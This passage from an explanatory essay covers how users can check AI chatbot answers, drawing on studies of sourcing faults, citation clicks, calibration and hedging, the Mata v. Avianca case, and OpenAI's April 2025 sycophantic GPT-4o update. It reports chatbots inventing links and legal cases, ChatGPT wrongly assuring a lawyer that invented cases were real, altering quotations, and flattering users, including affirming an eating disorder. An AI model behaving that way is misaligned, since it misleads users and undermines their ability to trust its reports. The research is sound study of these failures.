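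Gemini accounts for much of the 31% of answers with significant sourcing faults. It had such faults in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall share would have been about 18%.

Faults turned up at every step of checking a source. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced plausible links to pages that never existed, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages, including a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. Finland's Yle called such padding "ceremonial citations". Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. In one, Perplexity changed a British union leader's "savage pay cuts"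 to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. A user could have found the change by searching the cited page.

The graders had an interest in the result because their employers, the broadcasters, want more control over how AI companies use their work. Canada's CBC/Radio-Canada is among several media organisations suing OpenAI. The questions also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. But a broadcaster's journalists know better than anyone what it has published. Their interest might bias their judgement of tone or context, but it could hardly affect their finding on whether a page exists.

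### Better answers in 2026, sometimes from the wrong page

On the BBC's own questions, the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, although the first round used mostly paid versions and the second used free ones. Tests in 2026 used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable with these figures, but they suggest that the assistants' main weakness has changed.

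In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Four chatbots scored above 90%, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6% and Grok 4 at 95.0%. Earlier Gemini and Grok models had been among the worst in the Tow Center's test. Accuracy fell by 16–17% on average when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options. BBC reports are also unusually easy to find on the web, so results for a small local paper would probably be worse.

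More than 70% of the remaining errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong page or no relevant page. When it found the right one, it almost always took the right answer from it. This makes errors harder for a user to catch, because when a chatbot accurately reports the wrong page, the link opens and the claim is there, but the answer is still wrong. For questions in Hindi, where accuracy was 79% against 89–91% for the other languages, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details. A user therefore needs to check that the page concerns the same event as the question. The user also needs to check the page's date, since an old article can support an outdated figure. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*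 reports mostly accurate answers but some outdated information that the chatbots presented as current.

Users can also cause errors by misremembering a story. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by making a detail false in some questions. Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on accurate questions scored 19–70% on the altered ones, and the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Opening the source would often reveal the mistake, but only to a user willing to doubt their question as well as the answer.

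A page can also be real and relevant but unreliable. In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. These links pass the first three steps because somebody has paid to publish a page that says exactly what the chatbot repeats. To check further, a voter has to find out who owns the site or consult a rating. NewsGuard sells such ratings, so it has a financial interest in showing that readers need them.

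In 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

### How often people open the links

Some answers cite no source for the user to open. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, for 3,481 medical questions. About 9% of the summaries cited no source, and this was more common for longer, more complex and riskier questions. Someone asking about a blood-pressure tablet could therefore have no source to check when they most need one.

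People seldom click the source links they are given. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one, although 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when there was a summary and on 15% when there was none. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

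The 1% figure may be slightly low. Pew collected at most three links from each summary, so it would have missed a click on a fourth, and it reran the searches in April, when some summaries may have changed. Even so, no plausible correction would show that users regularly open the links. An unopened link doesn't always mean misplaced trust, since someone looking up a film's release date has little reason to check the source. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same percentages but appears to use the same data, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

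Chatbot users may click on links more often. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. That figure depends on people's memory of their own habits, and "click through" could mean once a day or once a month.

Even a conscientious user will rarely open every link. The medical AI Overviews that cited any sources had 8.5 on average. If an answer has eight links and one doesn't support its claim, a user who opens two at random has a one in four chance of finding it. It makes more sense to open the link beside the sentence that would do the most harm if it were wrong.

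### Whether links raise trust without being opened

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, separated the effect of having links from the effect of reading them. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the real links with links from other participants' questions.

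In one experiment, people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. Five citations earned no more trust than one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and rated those answers lower. The experiment doesn't show whether checking made people suspicious or whether they checked because they were already suspicious.

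All the answers came from the same model, and the researchers added the links afterwards by running the finished text through a search engine. Participants were shown links at random, so links were as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. Goldman's ratio for the presence of links was therefore exactly 1, but participants still trusted answers with links more.

Links can be a little more informative outside the experiment. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots became 31–46% less accurate on the day's news when they couldn't search the web, so a link may at least indicate that a search took place. But the same experiment by Ding and colleagues shows how easily a developer could add relevant links to an answer that was not based on a search. A developer could also test links automatically and delete the dead ones, so that every remaining link would pass the first step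 without the answers being any more accurate.

*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which trust in AI answers depended on the news brands they cited. Relying on the brand makes sense if it published the claim. If it didn't, the chatbot's mistake can also reduce trust in the publisher. In BBC research cited in the EBU study, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

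### Evidence on the same screen

People check much more when checking is easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 non-experts eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. The AI was wrong on half the claims. Two evidence documents were one click away on the same page. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

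| Explanation shown | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. Overall, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, so they made the appropriate choice about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if they had accepted every verdict.

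The certainty figure influenced participants, who used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. It was no help in judging the verdicts, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels.

Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues note that only 10–28% of people clicked in earlier experiments with links to outside pages. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had them.

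The experiment cannot show whether the documents improved participants' judgement, because it had no comparison group without them. Participants were also paid to assess the claim and had no other task. The researchers removed the hardest step of the check, judging the source's reliability, by hiding the names of the sources and telling participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to work out the source anyway, and took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality, which anyone could exploit by making up numbers. Even under these favourable conditions, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

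### Asking ChatGPT whether its cases were real

Some users ask the chatbot about its source instead of opening the source themselves. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with some 30 years' experience, did this in *Mata v. Avianca*. His client was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim as too late. Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and in March 2023 his firm filed a brief that cited several cases ChatGPT had invented. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a decision of a federal appeals court.

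Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it said they were also real and were in the main legal databases. Avianca's lawyers looked and couldn't find them. When Judge Kevin Castel ordered the firm to produce the decisions, it filed texts that ChatGPT had written. The appeals court's clerk then confirmed that the docket number on *Varghese* belonged to a different case. In June 2023 Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel especially objected that they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

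The second step, checking whether the source exists, takes no legal expertise, though Schwartz had more than enough to judge a precedent. A court clerk could look up a case by name or docket number without reading the argument. Schwartz's question to ChatGPT didn't test whether the case existed, although it felt like the same check. The ChatGPT of early 2023 had no legal database to consult, so its answer could as easily be yes for an invented case as for a real one. The reply was a *self-report*, a model's statement about its own knowledge, and it gave Schwartz no evidence beyond the citation he already doubted.

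A chatbot that can search the web may do better, because it can look for the case and return a link. The link is the useful part of the reply, but the user still has to open it, because two years after *Mata* the EBU and BBC found assistants inventing web addresses too.

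## Confident wording and long explanations

A user who gets no links, or doesn't open them, still has the wording of the answer. People learn a lot from each other's wording. When a pharmacist says "I'd have to look that up," the customer learns that the pharmacist isn't sure. A chatbot's wording would be useful in the same way only if it varied with how likely the answer was to be right and users read that variation correctly.

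In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well this works. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions and a model's answer to each, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects.

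The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every token that could come next. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, scaled them to add up to 1, and used the chosen letter's probability as the model's internal confidence. Trivia questions have no fixed options, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Chatbots don't normally show users these numbers.

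### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and how often the answer is correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|.

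Suppose the man with the blood-pressure tablet rates 20 answers. He gives 15 of them a 90% chance of being right, and nine (60%) are right. He gives the other five a 50% chance, and three (also 60%) are right. His ECE is 15/20 × 0.30 + 5/20 × 0.10, or 0.25. He was overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second, but the ECE includes only the size of each gap, not its direction.

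He could cut his ECE to zero by rating every answer at 60%, but he still wouldn't know which answers to act on. That takes *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so the score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. If ties count as half, the man scores 0.5 before and after he corrects his ratings.

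The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o, while people who read the same models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. People were also much worse calibrated than the models, mainly because they overestimated how likely the multiple-choice answers were to be correct. For GPT-3.5, their expected calibration error was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

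The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers chose questions that spanned the models' levels of internal confidence, so the models got only 50–63% of them right. Anyone who expected a chatbot to do better than that would have overrated it. But a high general expectation raises ratings for right and wrong answers alike, so it can't explain why people were so poor at telling them apart.

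### Length and hedging

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the models wrote explanations at three lengths and three levels of certainty. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in bare answers. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, which is effectively no difference. Length is one of the easiest cues to produce, since the researchers changed it with a phrase in the prompt.

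Participants had the least confidence in answers worded with "I am not sure", more in those with "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those with "I am sure". Each question appeared about equally often with each level of certainty, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right. To estimate the effect of accurate hedges, the researchers re-analyzed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model gave a low probability. In these ratings, people's calibration and discrimination both came closer to the models', though a gap remained. Because the re-analysis used existing ratings, it doesn't show how people would respond over months to a chatbot that hedged accurately.

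Matched wording didn't improve the answers people chose for themselves on the multiple-choice questions. They could see which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to replace them. Across these experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The man with the tablet is in a better position, because he can take a doubtful answer to a pharmacist. But he depends on the developer to match the wording to probabilities he can't see.

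### Stated confidence in newer models

All three models are now old. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 newer models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each of their answers was right. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, this time in a form where 0 is perfect and higher scores are worse. Someone who picked one of the four options at random and always gave a 25% chance of being right would score about 0.19.

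Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score among the 15 models, at 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on its reasoning setting. Five models scored worse than random guessing at 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the worst score, 0.367.

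The best models' stated confidence is therefore somewhat informative, at least when a user asks for a percentage. However, the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. The human baseline is also weak because it comes from one volunteer. A user who doesn't know which version is answering can't tell whether "90% sure" comes from a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro or one like Flash-Lite.

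Even a leading model's stated confidence can be useless on a particular task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow question in its title. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so stated confidence was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models often contain useful information about their accuracy that doesn't reach the text. It reports a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy that was almost unrelated to the signal behind stated confidence.

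Most users see a model's confidence expressed in words rather than percentages. Even if a model uses "perhaps" differently from a person, users could learn what it means if the model uses it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated several more answers to each question, counted how many contradicted the original statement, and took fewer contradictions to mean higher internal confidence. They then averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase.

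Different phrases had similar average confidence levels, and these averages shifted between kinds of task. For GPT-5, a phrase's average differed from the confidence behind individual sentences by 0.11 on similar questions and by 0.26 on questions from other sets. In most models, much of the consistency came from the contrast between hedged sentences and unhedged ones. A user can therefore learn a little from whether a chatbot hedges, but not much from its choice of hedge.

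### How training affects calibration

Part of the problem comes from *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a model that merely continues text into one that answers questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning. All six became more accurate but worse calibrated. In chat format, the larger Qwen3 model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 to 0.14, and the larger Gemma 3 model's rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

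Training on human approval probably contributes to long, confident answers. Typically, people choose between pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high and low confidence scores to identical answers, and reward models consistently rated the high-confidence versions better, even when people had rejected the answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and AI judges favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time. Training may therefore encourage the same kind of answers that participants in the Steyvers study overrated.

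Besides human approval, rewards for correct answers can also make a model overconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that small models became most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score answers this way, so developers who compete on them have a reason to train models to guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added a reward for accurate stated confidence, which greatly improved calibration while accuracy stayed high. Developers can therefore reduce overconfidence, but users can't easily see whether they have.

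### How users respond to doubt

Hedges help only if users act on them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. When users replied to an answer that made a checkable claim or recommendation, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Requests for evidence or confirmation, relative to carrying on without comment, were only about 10% more common when the answer was hedged. The records leave out people who stopped replying, and they don't show whether anyone checked the answer elsewhere.

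Almost a third of the answers appealed to research, reports or experts, while 1.3% contained a web address. The software that counted these appeals wrongly included many phrases, and the records may have lost some links, but a corrected estimate is still about 16 appeals for every address. A phrase such as "research shows" suggests that a source exists without giving the user one to check.

A confident tone can make people less critical even when they don't report more trust. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI system's moral judgement about an illustrated scenario, along with its reasoning. People were less likely to report an error when the reasoning used words such as "definitely" and "obvious" than when its tone was neutral, but they agreed with the judgement about as often and trusted the system about as much with either tone.

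Some ways of displaying uncertainty can discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. Another display, which showed uncertainty about relations within the answer, led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. These people also reported relying more on the AI, including its information about its own uncertainty.

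### Asking the same question again

A user can get another cue by asking the same question again. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so when a model's probabilities are split between two answers, it will sometimes give one and sometimes the other. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites many studies in which models changed their answers when researchers repeated a question, reworded it or challenged the first reply.

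If the chatbot first tells the man that the painkiller is safe with his tablet and then that it isn't, at least one answer is wrong. He can check this directly without knowing any pharmacology, but the check doesn't show him which answer to believe. The answers must also contradict each other about the same facts. Two answers can give the same advice in different words, and a chatbot that searches the web may have found a newer page the second time.

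Agreement is much weaker evidence, because repetition exposes only the errors that vary. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a chatbot always answers 80 correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to 10, and picks at random between one right and one wrong answer on the last 10. Someone who asks each question once will get 15 wrong answers on average. Someone who asks three times and accepts only unanimous answers will accept about 92, of which about 11 will be wrong, so the error rate falls only from 15% to 12%. Asking more often can't bring it below 11%, because the 10 fixed errors come back every time. A model may repeat such an error because the mistake was common in its training text. Asking again then gives no independent confirmation, as with Goldman's disciple, who repeats whatever the first expert believes.

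It is better to repeat the question in a new conversation, which doesn't contain the model's first answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how they measured confidence. They suggest presenting the chatbot's answer as the user's own and then asking how likely it is to be right, which improved calibration in the six open models. This could backfire with a sycophantic chatbot, which might approve the answer because it appears to be the user's.

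Developers can also easily make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. If they set its *temperature*, which controls how random its choices are, to zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable token, so repeated answers nearly always agree. Steyvers and colleagues used this setting for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on the multiple-choice questions.

### What explanations add

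A single answer can also contradict itself, which is a good reason to read the explanation. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share just under half. People agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and with 70% when it contradicted itself.

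Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. If those proportions held generally, a contradiction would be strong evidence of a wrong answer, but its absence would raise a user's confidence in an answer only from 50% to 57%. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. When there were no links, they raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. ChatGPT wrote both sets of explanations after the researchers asked it why each answer was correct, so a plausible explanation for a wrong answer is very easy to produce.

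Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates maths and science problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with AI answers that were right half the time. A *reasoning trace* is the text that some models generate before their final answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
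|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Overall, people judged 60% of answers correctly with the trace, the same as with arguments for and against. Those arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47%, but this could easily be chance, since each group had only 25 people and made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Asking a chatbot for the best case against its own answer is still worth trying, since it takes one sentence.

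An explanation can help a user catch some kinds of error more than others. Park and colleagues planted mistakes in the reasoning they showed people, who reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and only 39% of those that left out an important step. They reported an error in 16% of explanations with nothing wrong. Omissions were also the most common fault in the reasoning that AI models produced without tampering. A man whose kidney disease makes a painkiller dangerous may see nothing wrong with an explanation that never mentions kidney disease.

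Explanations did not significantly change people's decisions in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, probably because participants had the source documents on the same page. Some participants said comparing the explanation with the documents helped them see where the AI had gone wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, people who were given links opened one only about a quarter of the time, and an explanation still raised their agreement with wrong answers. The man with the tablet would do best to read the chatbot's explanation next to the painkiller's leaflet, where he could find a warning that the chatbot had left out.

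## Agreeable manner: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Answers differ in manner as well as in wording and length. They can be friendly or curt, and they can agree or disagree with the user. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it wanted the model's default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective". Its fuller second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they produced a model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged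 them to act on impulse.

The feedback came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click to rate an answer. The update added these ratings to the reward signals that score the model's answers in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If quality counts for 90% of the total and approval for 10%, the honest answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.72. If quality counts for only 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.74. Training would then favour flattery, even though nobody had changed how quality was scored.

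OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no weights or test scores that would let outsiders check it. Other research partly supports the explanation. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which both human raters and models trained on their ratings often preferred sycophantic answers to truthful corrections. In *Social Sycophancy* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that human preference datasets used for training also reward sycophancy towards people asking for personal advice.

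But ratings may not be the only cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed a small open model, SmolLM3, through its training. The model validated the user in 81% of its replies to open-ended questions after learning from example answers but before preference training, and in 76% after preference training. The example answers may have taught it the habit, though if other models wrote them, the habit could still have come from ratings originally.

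### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. Results from its standard tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

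Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. Users liked the update, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the model's excessive agreeableness because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well on a test of approval. Public rankings based on users' votes have the same weakness.

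The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, but users noticed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes their complaints and gives a disturbing example, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and got them. By 30 April, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) had called the fault "a big story" and heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

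OpenAI says that by Sunday it could see the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first account, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

Users therefore helped cause the fault and expose it. A thumbs-up records that one person liked one answer. Someone whose business plan gets lavish praise cannot tell from that conversation whether the plan is good. But people who compare replies can see that the chatbot praises everyone's plans, even terrible ones. Comparing replies exposed the fault in April 2025 because the flattery was extreme and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users would have had much less to notice or share if the flattery had been milder.

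OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to announce even subtle changes. A user can check whether an announcement appears, but has to trust the company about the testing.

### How flattery affects trust

Milder sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models from several companies endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose cases in which the voters had blamed the person asking, but the models still took that person's side 51% of the time on average.

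Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life in an eight-round live chat. Half talked to a model that endorsed their actions and half to one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

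They also rated the model's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted its ability and integrity more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Participants often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". Sycophancy should have lowered their trust, because a model that endorses everyone gives no evidence about who is right.

The study compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. In the live chats, nobody could establish who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The other two experiments avoid this problem, because every participant imagined being the person Reddit voters had blamed in a dispute, and they found larger effects. In an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those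 who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

### Friendly tone and accuracy

The same researchers also tested tone separately from agreement. In one experiment, some replies were warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how far participants thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. In another experiment, the researchers told some people that a reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI system. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

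Seeing an AI system as human-like may affect some kinds of trust more than others. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a page with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant displayed either one function or three, with or without a short reason for its output. People noticed the extra functions, but neither the functions nor the reasons reliably made the assistant seem more intelligent or trustworthy. Participants who saw it as more like a person tended to think it had their interests at heart, but they did not reliably rate its competence or principles higher once the researchers accounted for how intelligent it seemed. This is a correlation, and believing that the assistant meant well may have made it seem more human.

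Developers can make a model friendlier with very little training, and people may read that friendliness as a sign of good intentions. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing their content. Training on the rewritten replies made five models noticeably warmer, and most of the change came in the first two passes through the data.

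Making the models warmer also made them less accurate. On questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in a question about the capital of France followed by "I think the answer is London", and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

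To check whether retraining itself caused the problem, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These versions performed about as well as the originals or better. The warm models mostly matched the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. A user who asks a chatbot to be more supportive could make its answers slightly worse.

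These models are now old, and companies may have better ways of combining warmth with accuracy. The experiment compared versions of the same model, so it doesn't show that the friendliest chatbot on sale is the least accurate. A warm version of a strong model can easily be more accurate than a cold version of a weak one. For the man with the blood-pressure tablet, the result matters most if he tells the chatbot that he is worried and already half believes the painkiller is safe, because both kinds of statement made warm models do worse.

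### Warning labels

Lawmakers in California and New York have considered requiring warnings on companion chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings protect people from sycophancy. The researchers registered their predictions and methods in advance. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict over eight rounds, as in the earlier live-chat experiment, but this time all of them talked to a sycophantic model.

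One group saw no label. A second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third saw a warning about sycophancy: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning with a sentence added about harm to relationships and well-being. Each banner stayed above the chat throughout.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect, but the two explicit warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot. The largest drop was 0.18 standard deviations, so about 57% of people who saw no label trusted the chatbot's integrity more than the average person who saw that warning did. People who saw a warning also found the chatbot a little less objective and were less inclined to return to it.

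Participants who saw the warnings were about as convinced that they were in the right in their own conflict, and about as willing to make amends, as those who saw none. The data don't rule out a small reduction in that conviction, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. A user who feels sceptical after reading the warning may still be nearly as susceptible as before.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's influence may come from the feeling of being understood, which the labels didn't change. People may also accept that chatbots in general flatter users but doubt that the one they are using is flattering them. A general warning can't settle that doubt, because it gives no evidence about the particular answer.

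### Telling the story from the other side

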